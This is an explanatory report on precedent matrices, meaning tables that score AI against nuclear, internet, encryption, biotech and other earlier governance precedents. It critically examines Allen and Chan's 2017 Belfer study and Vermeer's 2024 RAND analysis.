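# Comparison matrices that score AI against earlier governance precedents

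## What a precedent matrix is and what it is used for

A precedent matrix is a table that rates several earlier technologies or problems, and usually artificial intelligence (AI), on the same features. It is used to decide which precedent AI governance should learn from. A precedent includes both the earlier technology or problem and the rules and institutions that came to govern it, so the nuclear precedent includes treaties and inspectors as well as the technology. The usual candidates are nuclear technology, climate change, aviation, biotechnology, the internet and finance.

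Officials have reason to want such a table because people keep offering them ready-made models for governing AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world may need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Japan Today's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, wants the United Nations to work inside the laboratories that build AI, as the IAEA works inside nuclear facilities.

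The favoured model in Washington changed from month to month. In early May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared a planned scheme for vetting AI models to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale. By July the outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Two weeks later the White House was considering a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the draft order for such a body then stalled. Representative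 Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies like those of national banks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, recommends the light-touch approach that President Clinton took to the early internet.

An official learns little from a label such as "FDA for AI". Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that drug companies must run clinical trials under a framework that the FDA sets. The draft order that Hassett had in mind gave the government 90 days' access to certain models before launch, which resembles an FDA review. But companies could decline to take part, and one clause expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Görgen (2026) concludes in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the comparison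 fails. He is surely right about the power to refuse approval, which is most of what people mean by "an FDA".

Two people can also agree on the precedent and draw opposite lessons from it. Cruz credits the light touch, along with shale gas and oil, for the growth of the American economy from roughly the size of the European Union's in 1993 to more than 50% larger. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes concentrated markets and widespread corporate surveillance over the same decades, and blames them on Congress's failure to write laws for the new industry. Cruz's figure doesn't show how much the light touch contributed, because he names a second cause himself and the two economies differ in many other ways. More fundamentally, the two sides disagree about which results count, but neither has to say so if they argue only about "the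 internet approach" as a whole.

### From one analogy to several

In 2023, AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorted them into five groups, by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what unintended effects it has. He also noted which issues each analogy draws policymakers' attention to. For example, someone who thinks of AI as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons will worry about proliferation and races between states, while someone who thinks of it as the new electricity will worry about industrial use and inequality.

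The choice of comparison can have legal consequences. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for what their users post. Maas explains that a company may get some of that protection if a court treats its chatbot as a kind of search engine, but may be liable for the chatbot's output if the court treats it as a creator of content. Similarly, people who call for an IAEA or an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for AI have usually already taken a view on which of AI's problems need global governance and whether states could agree to create the body.

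Maas objects to relying on a single analogy mainly because it hides the alternatives and can miss an important trait of the technology or suggest one it lacks. He recommends asking what else AI could have been compared with and which features the chosen comparison leaves out. He does not claim that framing decides everything. In a 2011 experiment he cites, participants who read of crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order measures, while those who read of it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures, though most of the "virus" group still favoured law and order.

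The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May had already proposed a routine for this in *Thinking in Time* (1986). The book grew out of a course they taught together at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and, as The Good Men Project recounts, started from the premise that policymakers will draw on historical analogies whatever anyone advises. *The use of history for business decision makers* (2011) summarizes the routine: for each of several analogues, the user writes down its similarities to the present situation, its differences from it, and what follows from both.

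A precedent matrix goes a step further by requiring its author to ask the same questions of every precedent. An official who follows Neustadt and May might note, under "nuclear", that inspectors have something to inspect, and under "internet", that private firms lead the field. Both notes are true, but they concern different things, so the two lists do not allow a comparison. However, a matrix tends to leave out whatever is peculiar to one case. Deterrence, for example, shaped nuclear governance profoundly but has no counterpart in aviation, so a shared set of columns will probably omit it.

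No earlier technology matches AI on every feature that affects its governance, and a list of those features can have more than fifty entries. A six-column table therefore leaves most of them out. The choice of columns matters because how similar two things are depends on which features are counted, as has been formally proved.

### The parts of a matrix

The blank example below has two precedents and three dimensions. A dimension is a feature on which the author rates every precedent.

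| | Verifiability | Physical chokepoint | Pace of change | Distance from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | … | … | … | |
| Nuclear technology | … | … | … | … |
| Internet | … | … | … | … |
| AI | … | … | … | 0 |

Each cell in the lower three rows holds a score, which may be a word such as "high", a yes or no, a number from 1 to 5, or a measured quantity such as a count of states. If the columns use different units, the author has to put them on one scale before combining them (normalisation). The weights set how much each dimension counts. An author who adds up the scores without weights is still choosing to count every dimension equally.

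The last part is the aggregation rule, which turns the scores into a conclusion. In the example, the author takes the gap between a precedent's score and AI's on each dimension, multiplies it by the dimension's weight, and adds up the results. The precedent with the lowest total is the closest. Another author might instead use a veto, rejecting any precedent that differs from AI on some essential point, however well it fits elsewhere. The two rules can lead to different conclusions from the same scores. If a table gives only scores, without weights or a rule, readers have to combine them using their own judgment.

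### Six common dimensions

| Dimension | Definition | Nuclear technology | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | How reliably an outsider can check whether an actor keeps to a rule | Inspectors measure uranium and plutonium at declared sites | A user cannot see what a company does with personal data once it has them |
| Physical chokepoint | A scarce, traceable material or machine without which nobody can make or use the technology | A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Nothing comparable: ordinary computers run openly published protocols |
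| State versus private control | Whether governments or firms own and direct the leading development | Governments directed the weapons programmes | Public money built the early network; firms have led since the 1990s |
| Pace of change | How fast capabilities change relative to the time needed to make rules | A treaty of 1968 still covers the materials that matter | Congress passed Section 230 two years before Google existed |
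| Diffusion | How many actors can obtain a given capability, and how soon after the first one | Nine states have nuclear weapons after eight decades | Billions of people came online within about three decades |
| Harm type | Whether the harm is sudden or gradual, local or global, accidental or deliberate, reversible or not | A detonation kills at once, and nobody can undo it | Loss of privacy builds up through many small acts |

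Some of these dimensions are awkward to score. Harm type combines four questions in one column, and a reactor accident and a nuclear war would get different answers to at least two of them. Pace of change is a ratio, so a precedent can look "slow" because its technology changed little or because its regulators acted quickly. Verifiability and chokepoints also overlap. Nuclear inspectors can check compliance largely because there is a scarce material to measure, so adding the two scores counts that fact twice.

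### The six precedents

Nuclear governance covers weapons and the civilian materials a state could use to make them. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects those materials under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Far fewer states have nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s, though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal.

Climate governance tries to limit greenhouse-gas emissions. The IPCC assesses the science, while states negotiate under the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change and make national pledges under the 2015 Paris Agreement. Many other bodies are also involved and no single one is in charge, an arrangement scholars call a regime complex. Nearly every state takes part, but global emissions are still well above their 1992 level.

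In civil aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets common standards, and national regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration certify aircraft and crews. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen steeply over the decades. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, showed the danger of a regulator relying too heavily on the manufacturer's own checks.

Biotechnology includes several precedents. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering, and the US National Institutes of Health turned these into guidelines the next year. Laboratory work then spread without a known disaster. The FDA approves medicines made with genetic engineering. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

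The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards for the internet, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers coordinates domain names. According to Lawfare, the Clinton administration's Framework for Global Electronic Commerce established that the private sector should lead. From the mid-1990s, the US Federal Trade Commission used its general powers over unfair and deceptive practices to fill part of the regulatory gap. The internet grew enormously, but Cruz and his critics disagree about other parts of its record.

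In finance, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agrees on capital standards that national authorities apply to banks. In the United States, the SEC supervises the securities markets and oversees FINRA. Banks hold more capital than they did before the 2007–2009 crisis, but that crisis happened under an earlier version of the Basel standards.

### Features of the technology, the problem and the regime

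A single table may mix features of the technology, the problem and the regime, meaning the norms and institutions that people built in response. A physical chokepoint is a feature of the technology. Conflicting incentives and scientific uncertainty are features of the problem. For example, a state that cuts emissions pays the whole cost and gets a small share of the benefit, whatever technology it uses. Inspection rights, penalties and voting rules are features of the regime.

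The distinction matters because a regime changes the other features over time. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly partly because governments controlled them, but an author may enter the slow spread as a fact about the technology that made control possible. The same goes for state control of nuclear technology in the United States, where Congress imposed a government monopoly on fissile material in 1946. It is circular to argue from such an entry that AI cannot have similar governance because it lacks the feature. The same problem affects verifiability, which depends both on how easily outsiders can detect a material and on whether a treaty gives them access.

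### Three uses

The least demanding use of a matrix is choosing cases to study. A researcher with time for three histories can use it to find some that resemble AI in different respects, or one that differs sharply as a contrast. Rough scores are enough, since a mistake only wastes some reading time.

Choosing an institution to copy also requires knowing which conditions it depended on and whether AI meets them, which a measure of overall similarity doesn't show. For example, Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA functions only because it is backed by nearly a century of federal securities law and by SEC supervision. They also quote the advocacy group Better Markets, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. AI in the United States has no equivalent body of law. A matrix could rate finance very close to AI on all six dimensions above and still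 miss this difference, because none of them records the law and supervision a regulator depends on.

The most ambitious use of a precedent matrix is to predict whether AI governance will work. This requires evidence, from many more than six cases, that high or low scores on the chosen dimensions go together with success or failure. Likeness to a precedent is not enough, because the closest precedent may be one whose governance failed, or one that succeeded by luck. Prediction also requires one definition of success for every row, rather than counting fewer nuclear states as success in one row and a bigger technology industry in another.

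## Allen and Chan, 2017: four military technologies on five dimensions

In July 2017 the Belfer Center published Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 132-page study requested by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Allen and Chan expected AI to matter at least as much to US national security as nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers and biotechnology had, so they looked at how the US government had handled those four. They call the cases nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotech.

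Allen and Chan compare the technologies in three tables. They rate the technologies on five dimensions in one, describe how the government managed each technology in another, and judge how well the government did in the third. Using separate tables keeps the features of each technology apart from the features of the regime that governed it.

### The five dimensions

Destructive potential is the harm the technology can do as a weapon. Cost is the money an actor needs to acquire it, and complexity is the expertise. Military and civil dual use is the extent to which soldiers and civilians rely on the same technology. The difficulty of espionage and monitoring is how hard it is for a government to learn what others are doing. This is roughly the inverse of verifiability, so a high rating means an inspector's job is harder.

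Allen and Chan shade each cell low, moderate or high. The examples below come from the general history of the four technologies, not from Allen and Chan's ratings.

| Dimension | Nuclear | Aerospace | Cyber | Biotech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive potential | One bomb destroyed most of Hiroshima | One air raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed tens of thousands | Attacks have mostly damaged data, money and services | A contagious pathogen could spread far beyond its target |
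| Cost | The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s money | A fighter jet costs tens of millions of dollars, a small drone a few hundred | Anyone can download simple attack tools free | Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $1,000 in 2017 |
| Complexity | Enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants | Few countries can build engines for combat jets | One graduate student wrote the Morris worm of 1988 | The cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and killed nobody |
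| Dual use | Enriched uranium can fuel reactors or bombs | Airliners and bombers use similar jet engines | Defenders and attackers probe networks with the same tools | Vaccine makers and weapons makers both grow pathogens |
| Difficulty of espionage and monitoring | Seismographs pick up underground tests | Satellites can photograph aircraft on a runway | Attack code may leave no trace until someone uses it | The Soviet weapons programme stayed largely hidden until defectors described it |

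A single shade can cover a wide range of cases. Cyber weapons include the Morris worm, which one student wrote, and Stuxnet, which damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and which experts usually attribute to the American and Israeli governments. Anyone rating the cost of "cyber" has to decide which of these to consider.

Espionage and monitoring can also differ in difficulty. Inspectors usually need the consent of the state they inspect, while spies do not. The intelligence agencies that IARPA serves care about both, but someone drafting a treaty mainly needs to know how hard monitoring is, and a single combined rating doesn't show that.

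### AI as "a worst-case scenario"

Allen and Chan rate AI high on destructive potential, dual use and the difficulty of espionage and monitoring. They say its cost and complexity vary but could be low. They conclude that AI could be "a worst-case scenario", but say precautions might improve its profile.

AI is at the low end of its cost range when it uses software that others have already developed. Advancing the field takes rare experts, but people with ordinary technical training can often apply existing methods. Allen and Chan expect commercial delivery drones to give weak states and non-state groups a kind of long-range precision strike. They also expect software to automate much of the skilled labour behind an advanced persistent threat, a long and stealthy intrusion into a network, so buyers could find such operations on the black market. Monitoring is hard because military and commercial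 projects use much the same people and hardware.

This conclusion is stronger because it doesn't depend on how the dimensions are weighted. A technology with the least favourable rating on every dimension ranks as the hardest to manage even if, for example, cost counts for more than dual use.

The ratings for destructive potential and cost describe partly different AI systems. The high rating for destructive potential covers speculative superintelligent systems as well as autonomous weapons and espionage, while the low cost applies to drones and ready-made software. In the worst case, a single system would be both highly destructive and cheap, but a cheap drone isn't as destructive as a nuclear weapon. Theft could make a more destructive system cheap, because a thief who copies an expensive AI model gets its capabilities without paying to develop them. But then the cost rating rests on an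 assumption about how well developers guard their models, which a government can change. The cost of building a leading model has also risen steeply since the 2017 ratings.

The "worst case" conclusion also depends on which end of each scale counts as bad. High dual use makes a technology harder to restrict, but it also gives civilians more to gain from it, and one of Allen and Chan's own policy goals is to support peaceful use. Low cost can make a weapon harder to control, but it can also make a great power more willing to give the weapon up. In Allen and Chan's account, the United States went from aggressively developing biological weapons to voluntary restraint because the weapons were becoming cheaper and simpler. A country that can afford expensive weapons has good reason to discourage cheap ones that its weaker rivals could also build. "Worst case" fairly describes the problem of keeping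 dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, but it doesn't necessarily apply to the study's other goals.

### From the histories to five lessons

The US government managed the four technologies very differently. Congress first gave the government a monopoly on nuclear technology, then let private companies own reactors from 1954. In aerospace, the government paid for research, bought combat aircraft from private firms and regulated civil flying. Military and intelligence agencies built cyber weapons, while companies largely defended their own networks. The army developed biological weapons until President Nixon ended the programme in 1969, and the National Institutes of Health later set rules for genetic engineering.

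Allen and Chan judge this record against three goals: preserving US technological leadership, supporting peaceful use of the technology, and mitigating catastrophic risk. They draw five lessons from it:

- Radical technological change produces radical ideas for policy.
- Arms races are sometimes unavoidable, but governments can manage them.
- Government must both promote and restrain commercial activity.
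- Government must set formal goals for safety and pay for them.
- As a technology changes, so does the national interest of the United States.

The lesson about radical ideas has good historical support. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI, including Allen and Chan (2017). She describes plans from the 1940s under which nations would have surrendered nuclear technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on dangerous activities. Influential Americans took such plans seriously for a few years, but none of the plans succeeded. The lesson is therefore a reason for officials to expect bold proposals, but it is little help in deciding which to adopt.

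Allen and Chan rely heavily on one episode for their lesson about arms races. In 1899 the great powers agreed at The Hague to ban aerial bombing, but by the First World War they were bombing one another. The lesson, Allen told Wired journalist Simonite (2017), is that some technologies are "so powerful as to be irresistible". He and Chan infer that preventing wider military use of AI is probably impossible.

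That is a lot to infer from the Hague ban. It covered explosives dropped from balloons and similar devices, four years before the Wright brothers flew, and it lasted only five years. The powers let it expire, and when others renewed it in 1907, France and Germany did not sign. The episode shows that states may decline to renew a temporary ban once a weapon looks useful, but not how a permanent ban with inspections would have fared. "Irresistible" is also too strong a word because another of the four cases includes the American decision to give up biological weapons. The Soviet Union secretly kept its own weapons programme, however, so the biotech case doesn't prove that bans work.

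Allen and Chan illustrate their lesson about commerce with the Rolls-Royce Nene, a jet engine that Britain sold to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet engineers copied it, and their version powered the MiG-15 fighters that flew against American and British forces in Korea. The example shows that a civilian sale can lead to soldiers' deaths. But Britain made that decision, while the tables assess the American government, so the lesson draws on evidence from outside the matrix.

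### What four cases can support

Four cases are far too few to use AI's profile to predict how its governance will turn out. Five dimensions with three shades each allow 243 profiles, and the table can contain at most four.

A small calculation shows how easily a pattern could arise by chance. Suppose the government succeeded with two technologies and failed with the other two. Now shade one dimension at random, giving each technology an equal chance of low, moderate or high. The probability that both successes rate above both failures, or both below, is 14/81, or about 17%. With five such dimensions, the probability that at least one of them sorts the cases perfectly is

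1 − (67/81)⁵ ≈ 61%.

With three successes and one failure, or the reverse, the figure would be about 72%. Real ratings aren't random, and complex technologies tend to be expensive, so neither number is an estimate for Allen and Chan's table. But even a perfect match between one dimension and the outcomes would be weak evidence in a table this small.

Allen and Chan report that safety improved in all four cases when the government created formal organisations to work on it and gave them enough money, talent and authority. They explain success by these features of the regime, not by the technology's profile. If they are right, an unfavourable profile makes the work harder but doesn't determine the outcome, so "worst case" isn't a forecast of failure.

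Allen and Chan base their explanation on comparing each technology before and after a reform. This is better than comparing nuclear weapons with computer viruses, but it doesn't rule out other causes. For example, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland in January 1968. That year the US military set numerical limits on the acceptable chance of an accidental nuclear explosion and stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. Fewer bombers in the air would have meant fewer accidents even without the new limits. The same problem is likely to recur because governments often create safety organisations just after a disaster, when several other things are changing too.

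The outcomes are hard to judge. A B-52 broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which detonated. Someone who defines success as the absence of a catastrophe would count that as a success, but someone who thinks the country was lucky would not. A few such judgments could change the result for nuclear technology, which is one of only four cases.

### Success by American standards

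The study was written for an American agency and reasonably used American goals, but those goals limit who else can use its results. In 1946 Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had worked on the wartime bomb. Britain then built its own and tested it in 1952. An American official might see the cut-off as protecting a lead, while anyone who wanted to limit the number of nuclear states would see it as failing to prevent one more.

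The goals can also conflict. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control, because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other. By then, the United States had lost its 1946 dominance. If they are right, a failure to preserve American leadership helped produce one of the main successes in limiting catastrophic risk.

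A table with a separate column for each goal can show both results but not that one helped to cause the other. If an official just counts successes, the two results cancel out. An official in Beijing or Brussels would have to replace the leadership column, and might well then prefer a different precedent.

### What the dimensions leave out

None of the five dimensions covers whether governments or firms lead the technology's development. This is odd, because Allen and Chan stress that most advances in AI come from companies and universities, and that private funding far exceeds the government's. They also describe a tense relationship between the government and some leading AI laboratories. They recommend more money for In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that invests in technology for the intelligence agencies, so that it can work more closely with commercial AI developers.

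Dual use doesn't show who controls a technology. Jet engines and machine learning both have military and civilian uses, but governments paid for much of the early work on jet engines, while companies lead in machine learning. Control was probably omitted because it looked like part of the government's response and so belonged in the table on management. That makes sense for nuclear technology, where Congress chose a government monopoly. But companies already led in AI when the government began to consider what to do, so their lead belongs with the conditions the government faces.

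*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) gives government control a larger role in a similar comparison. It describes railroads as widespread, with military and civilian uses but no destructive potential. It describes nuclear technology as highly destructive but manageable because it is relatively secure under government control. AI combines wide diffusion with the potential for great destruction. Allen and Chan's dimensions don't include government control, although its effects could appear as high cost or easy monitoring.

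The matrix also leaves out the balance between offence and defence. In the lesson about the changing national interest, Allen and Chan advise the United States to shape the cost, complexity and offence-defence balance of new military technologies. Their example is stealth aircraft, where American investment shifted that balance and built a lasting lead. Cost and complexity are among the matrix's five dimensions, but the balance is not, so AI gets no rating on it.

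Hatz lists five differences that critics usually raise between AI and nuclear weapons: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, non-state actors develop it, people disagree about its risks, and it moves fast in an uncertain direction. Allen and Chan's dimensions cover the difficulty of detection, and dual use captures part of "general-purpose". The other three have no column. A comparison of four technologies needn't include every objection to one analogy, but these three differences would matter to almost any attempt to govern AI.

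### The choice of cases and period

Allen and Chan chose technologies that had already transformed American national security. These cases suit a study of how governments cope with transformation, but they can't show whether AI will be transformative too. A fair test of that would also include military technologies that disappointed, such as the nuclear-powered bomber, which the United States cancelled in 1961 after spending about $1 billion.

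All four are also military cases. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) discusses the political scientist Michael Horowitz's argument that AI is much closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a weapon. If so, strategists should pay more attention to how armed forces reorganise to use it. A row for electricity would have drawn attention to factories, training and maintenance, which the five dimensions leave out, whereas nuclear technology and biotech draw attention to secrecy and treaties. The choice of rows can therefore influence the lessons as much as the choice of columns.

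The study mainly covers the early decades of each technology. This seems right for an official facing AI in 2017, because governments in those decades also knew little about the technology. The drawback is that some institutions took a long time to form. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came thirty years after the discovery of nuclear fission, so a record of only the first twenty years would have missed it.

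Allen and Chan admit that their tables oversimplify. Their lessons come from the histories of the four technologies, so one doubtful rating does little to weaken them. The simplification matters a good deal more for the claim that AI could be a worst case, because that claim comes from comparing the ratings. It matters especially for cost and complexity, where Allen and Chan give AI a range.

Hatz also defends such comparisons, finding that researchers often use nuclear history in ways that don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. They borrow concepts from it, learn which policies would fail for AI, and use it to make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. Allen and Chan use their four cases in a similar way. They never name a closest precedent or tell the government to copy the regime for any one technology.

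Allen and Chan's 11 recommendations also depend very little on the ratings. They could change any single shade in the first table by one step and still make all 11. Their advice that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies create AI safety organisations follows from the lesson about safety. Their advice to explore ways of countering AI-made forgeries comes from their analysis of AI itself and needs no precedent. They also recommend more money for basic research at several agencies, including IARPA, which had asked for the study.

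## RAND, 2024: four technologies on four yes-or-no characteristics

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, includes a table comparing nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering on four characteristics. Almost every entry is yes or no. Allen and Chan had earlier rated AI on each of their five dimensions, but Vermeer's table has no entry for AI. He instead says which precedent would suit AI depending on how it develops. He considers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code.

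### The choice of technologies and characteristics

Vermeer picked these technologies mainly because influential people already wanted to govern AI in similar ways. For nuclear technology, he cites Altman's call for a body like the IAEA. A 2023 open letter called on laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments, much as geneticists have called for pauses in their own field. For the internet, he cites Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which argues that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. The link is partly his own, since he admits that the statement doesn't mention the internet.

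He doesn't name anyone who wants to govern AI as the United States governed encryption. Encryption better fits his second reason, that the four technologies differ from one another and so offer a wider variety of lessons.

Choosing precedents that people already propose is practical, because officials will hear about them anyway, but it makes the table's rows depend on the current debate. The table omits civil aviation and financial regulation, although Hatz cites several proposals from 2024 or earlier that drew on them.

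The rule for choosing characteristics is looser still. Vermeer says he chose ones that "one or more" of the four examples share, and that the list isn't exhaustive. Almost any feature would qualify, since it only has to be true of one technology and doesn't have to have helped governance succeed.

The paper's own histories suggest that consensus on norms mattered more than the four characteristics in the table. American controls on encryption worked while universities and companies accepted the reasons for them, and failed once that agreement broke down. Encryption's four answers could have stayed the same throughout. Consensus on norms is the first of the three themes the paper draws from the histories, but the table omits it. Leaving it out is defensible because people can build a consensus, so it isn't a fixed feature of a technology. But without it, the table can't explain why governance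 of the same technology succeeded in one decade and failed in the next.

### The table

These are Vermeer's answers, with one row for each precedent:

| | Security or safety risks | Dual use | High barriers to compete in development | Controllable physical assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Decreasing over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
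| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The internet gets a "no" for risk because its early developers saw no overt danger to human safety or national security. Genetic engineering gets a "no" for dual use because Vermeer treats biological weapons as a separate subject and because, according to a footnote, the row refers to policies at the time of the 1975 Asilomar conference. The controllable assets for genetic engineering include cell cultures and human subjects, whose use in research is already subject to strict laws.

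"Controllable physical assets" is broader than a physical chokepoint because the assets needn't be scarce. The internet has no equivalent of enriched uranium, but governments have gained some control over it through the equipment that carries it. Encryption also runs on physical computers, but Vermeer answers "no" for it because it consists mainly of knowledge, algorithms and software. He later says that governments can probably always find some physical asset that gives them some control, so the answer depends on how much control counts as a "yes".

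### Three conditional conclusions

AI has no row because Vermeer thinks the term covers too many things. AI applications differ in their users, costs and risks, and the best approach to governing them will depend on how AI develops. He therefore offers three conditional conclusions.

Parts of nuclear governance may be useful for AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and involves physical assets that governments can monitor and control. In that case, an "IAEA for AI" might help, provided all parties also agree on the need to reduce certain risks. It should assure other countries that they can share in the benefits of AI without building their own research infrastructure.

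If AI poses minimal risks, the internet may be a useful model. Governments would leave most decisions to private bodies that set standards by consensus. They might still fund promising research that companies neglect, and step in to protect privacy or prevent biased decisions.

If AI is easy to develop but dangerous, governments should be wary of copying the controls on encryption. Vermeer suggests looking to genetic engineering, where trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on guidelines. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology or the National Academies might do this for AI. An international body could be modelled on the World Health Organization.

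Conditional conclusions don't go out of date when AI changes, but an official still has to decide which condition holds, and people disagree about that. For example, Vermeer says AI and nuclear technology both demand an extremely high level of technology and expertise. But *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) says AI has far lower barriers to entry, because models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

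Both claims can be true because developing a leading model is expensive but copying one is cheap, which also complicated Allen and Chan's cost rating. Vermeer's wording doesn't separate developing a model from obtaining one. The table covers barriers to competing in development, but his first condition is about the resources needed "to acquire and use" AI. This distinction can change the answer for AI, but it hardly matters for nuclear weapons, because a state that can't build a bomb can rarely get one any other way.

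The conditions also leave a gap. Four yes-or-no characteristics allow 16 profiles, and Vermeer's conclusions cover 14 of them as he summarizes them, without mentioning dual use. The other two profiles describe AI that is dangerous and expensive to develop but has no controllable physical assets. A costly model whose weights have leaked is at least close to this, and is likely enough to deserve its own conclusion.

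### Counting mismatches

The count below, including the ratings of AI, is this report's illustration; Vermeer does no arithmetic with his table. A "yes" counts as 1, a "no" as 0 and "decreasing" as ½. The distance between AI and a precedent is the sum of the gaps between their scores on the four characteristics, weighted equally.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models while their developers still control them, gets a yes on all four characteristics: it poses serious risks, has civilian and military uses, costs a great deal to develop, and needs large numbers of specialised chips. Openly released models get a yes on the first two and a no on the last two. Anyone can download the weights, and developers lose control of them after publication (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

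| Precedent | Distance from frontier AI | Distance from openly released models |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | 0 | 2 |
| Internet | 1½ | 2½ |
| Encryption products | 2 | 0 |
| Genetic engineering | 2 | 2 |
| Genetic engineering, recoded as dual use | 1 | 1 |

Frontier AI matches nuclear technology on all four characteristics, and openly released models match encryption on all four. Recoding a single cell would leave genetic engineering one mismatch away from both kinds of AI, making it the second-closest precedent to each. Scoring "decreasing" as 0 or 1 instead of a half point would matter much less, because the internet would move by only half a point and still wouldn't be the closest precedent to either kind of AI.

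The rating of openly released models depends more on how the question is read. Their "no" on barriers refers to obtaining a model. If the question is about developing a competitive one, as the table's heading suggests, the answer becomes "yes", and nuclear technology and encryption are tied at one mismatch each.

An exact match is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Vermeer says that the characteristics in his nuclear scenario could also describe automated vehicles, yet few people want an agency like the IAEA to govern cars. Near matches are almost unavoidable, because seven of the eight possible profiles with a "yes" for risk differ from some row in his original table on at most one characteristic.

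The distance between frontier AI and nuclear technology is zero, but the four questions don't cover several of the differences that critics of the comparison usually raise. Participants in discussions described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) pointed out that the private sector leads in AI and that the risks of nuclear weapons are comparatively well understood. Vermeer adds that the end product of AI development is digital files.

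### The closest precedent may be one to avoid

Encryption is the closest precedent for openly released models, but Vermeer calls the history of how the United States governed it a cautionary tale.

In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worried that strong encryption would spread abroad. It tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding research on the subject. It then warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a symposium on cryptography would break arms export rules, and the resulting publicity led to hearings in Congress. In 1979 the agency began working with academics, who came to accept some national security review of their research in return for limits on that review.

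That agreement didn't last. For two decades the government classed encryption as a munition and blocked exports of strong products unless they were exempt, for example because they reserved a decryption key for authorised requests. Meanwhile banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on encryption. In 1996 a National Research Council committee concluded that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks. New legislation and free-speech lawsuits weakened the controls, and the government dropped most of them within a few years.

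The controls probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but determined users got it anyway. Vermeer reports some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign competitors. The controls also led engineers to build weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, which left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023.

Most of this harm came from people obeying the rules. Vermeer's definition of a governance failure requires a breach of existing controls, so it would miss much of what went wrong with encryption. It does cover the Chinese scientist who claimed in 2018 to have created the first gene-edited babies, in violation of ministry regulations. Judging which precedents are worth copying also requires counting the harm done by rules that people followed.

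Encryption is still a useful precedent because it matches AI closely, so whatever undermined the encryption controls may undermine similar controls on AI. Vermeer warns against relying on control over the distribution of software or model weights, and against pitting national security against economic strength. He also notes that free-speech protections put the legal basis of the encryption controls in doubt. Vagle (2026) raises the same question about AI in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, saying it is unclear whether model weights count as speech.

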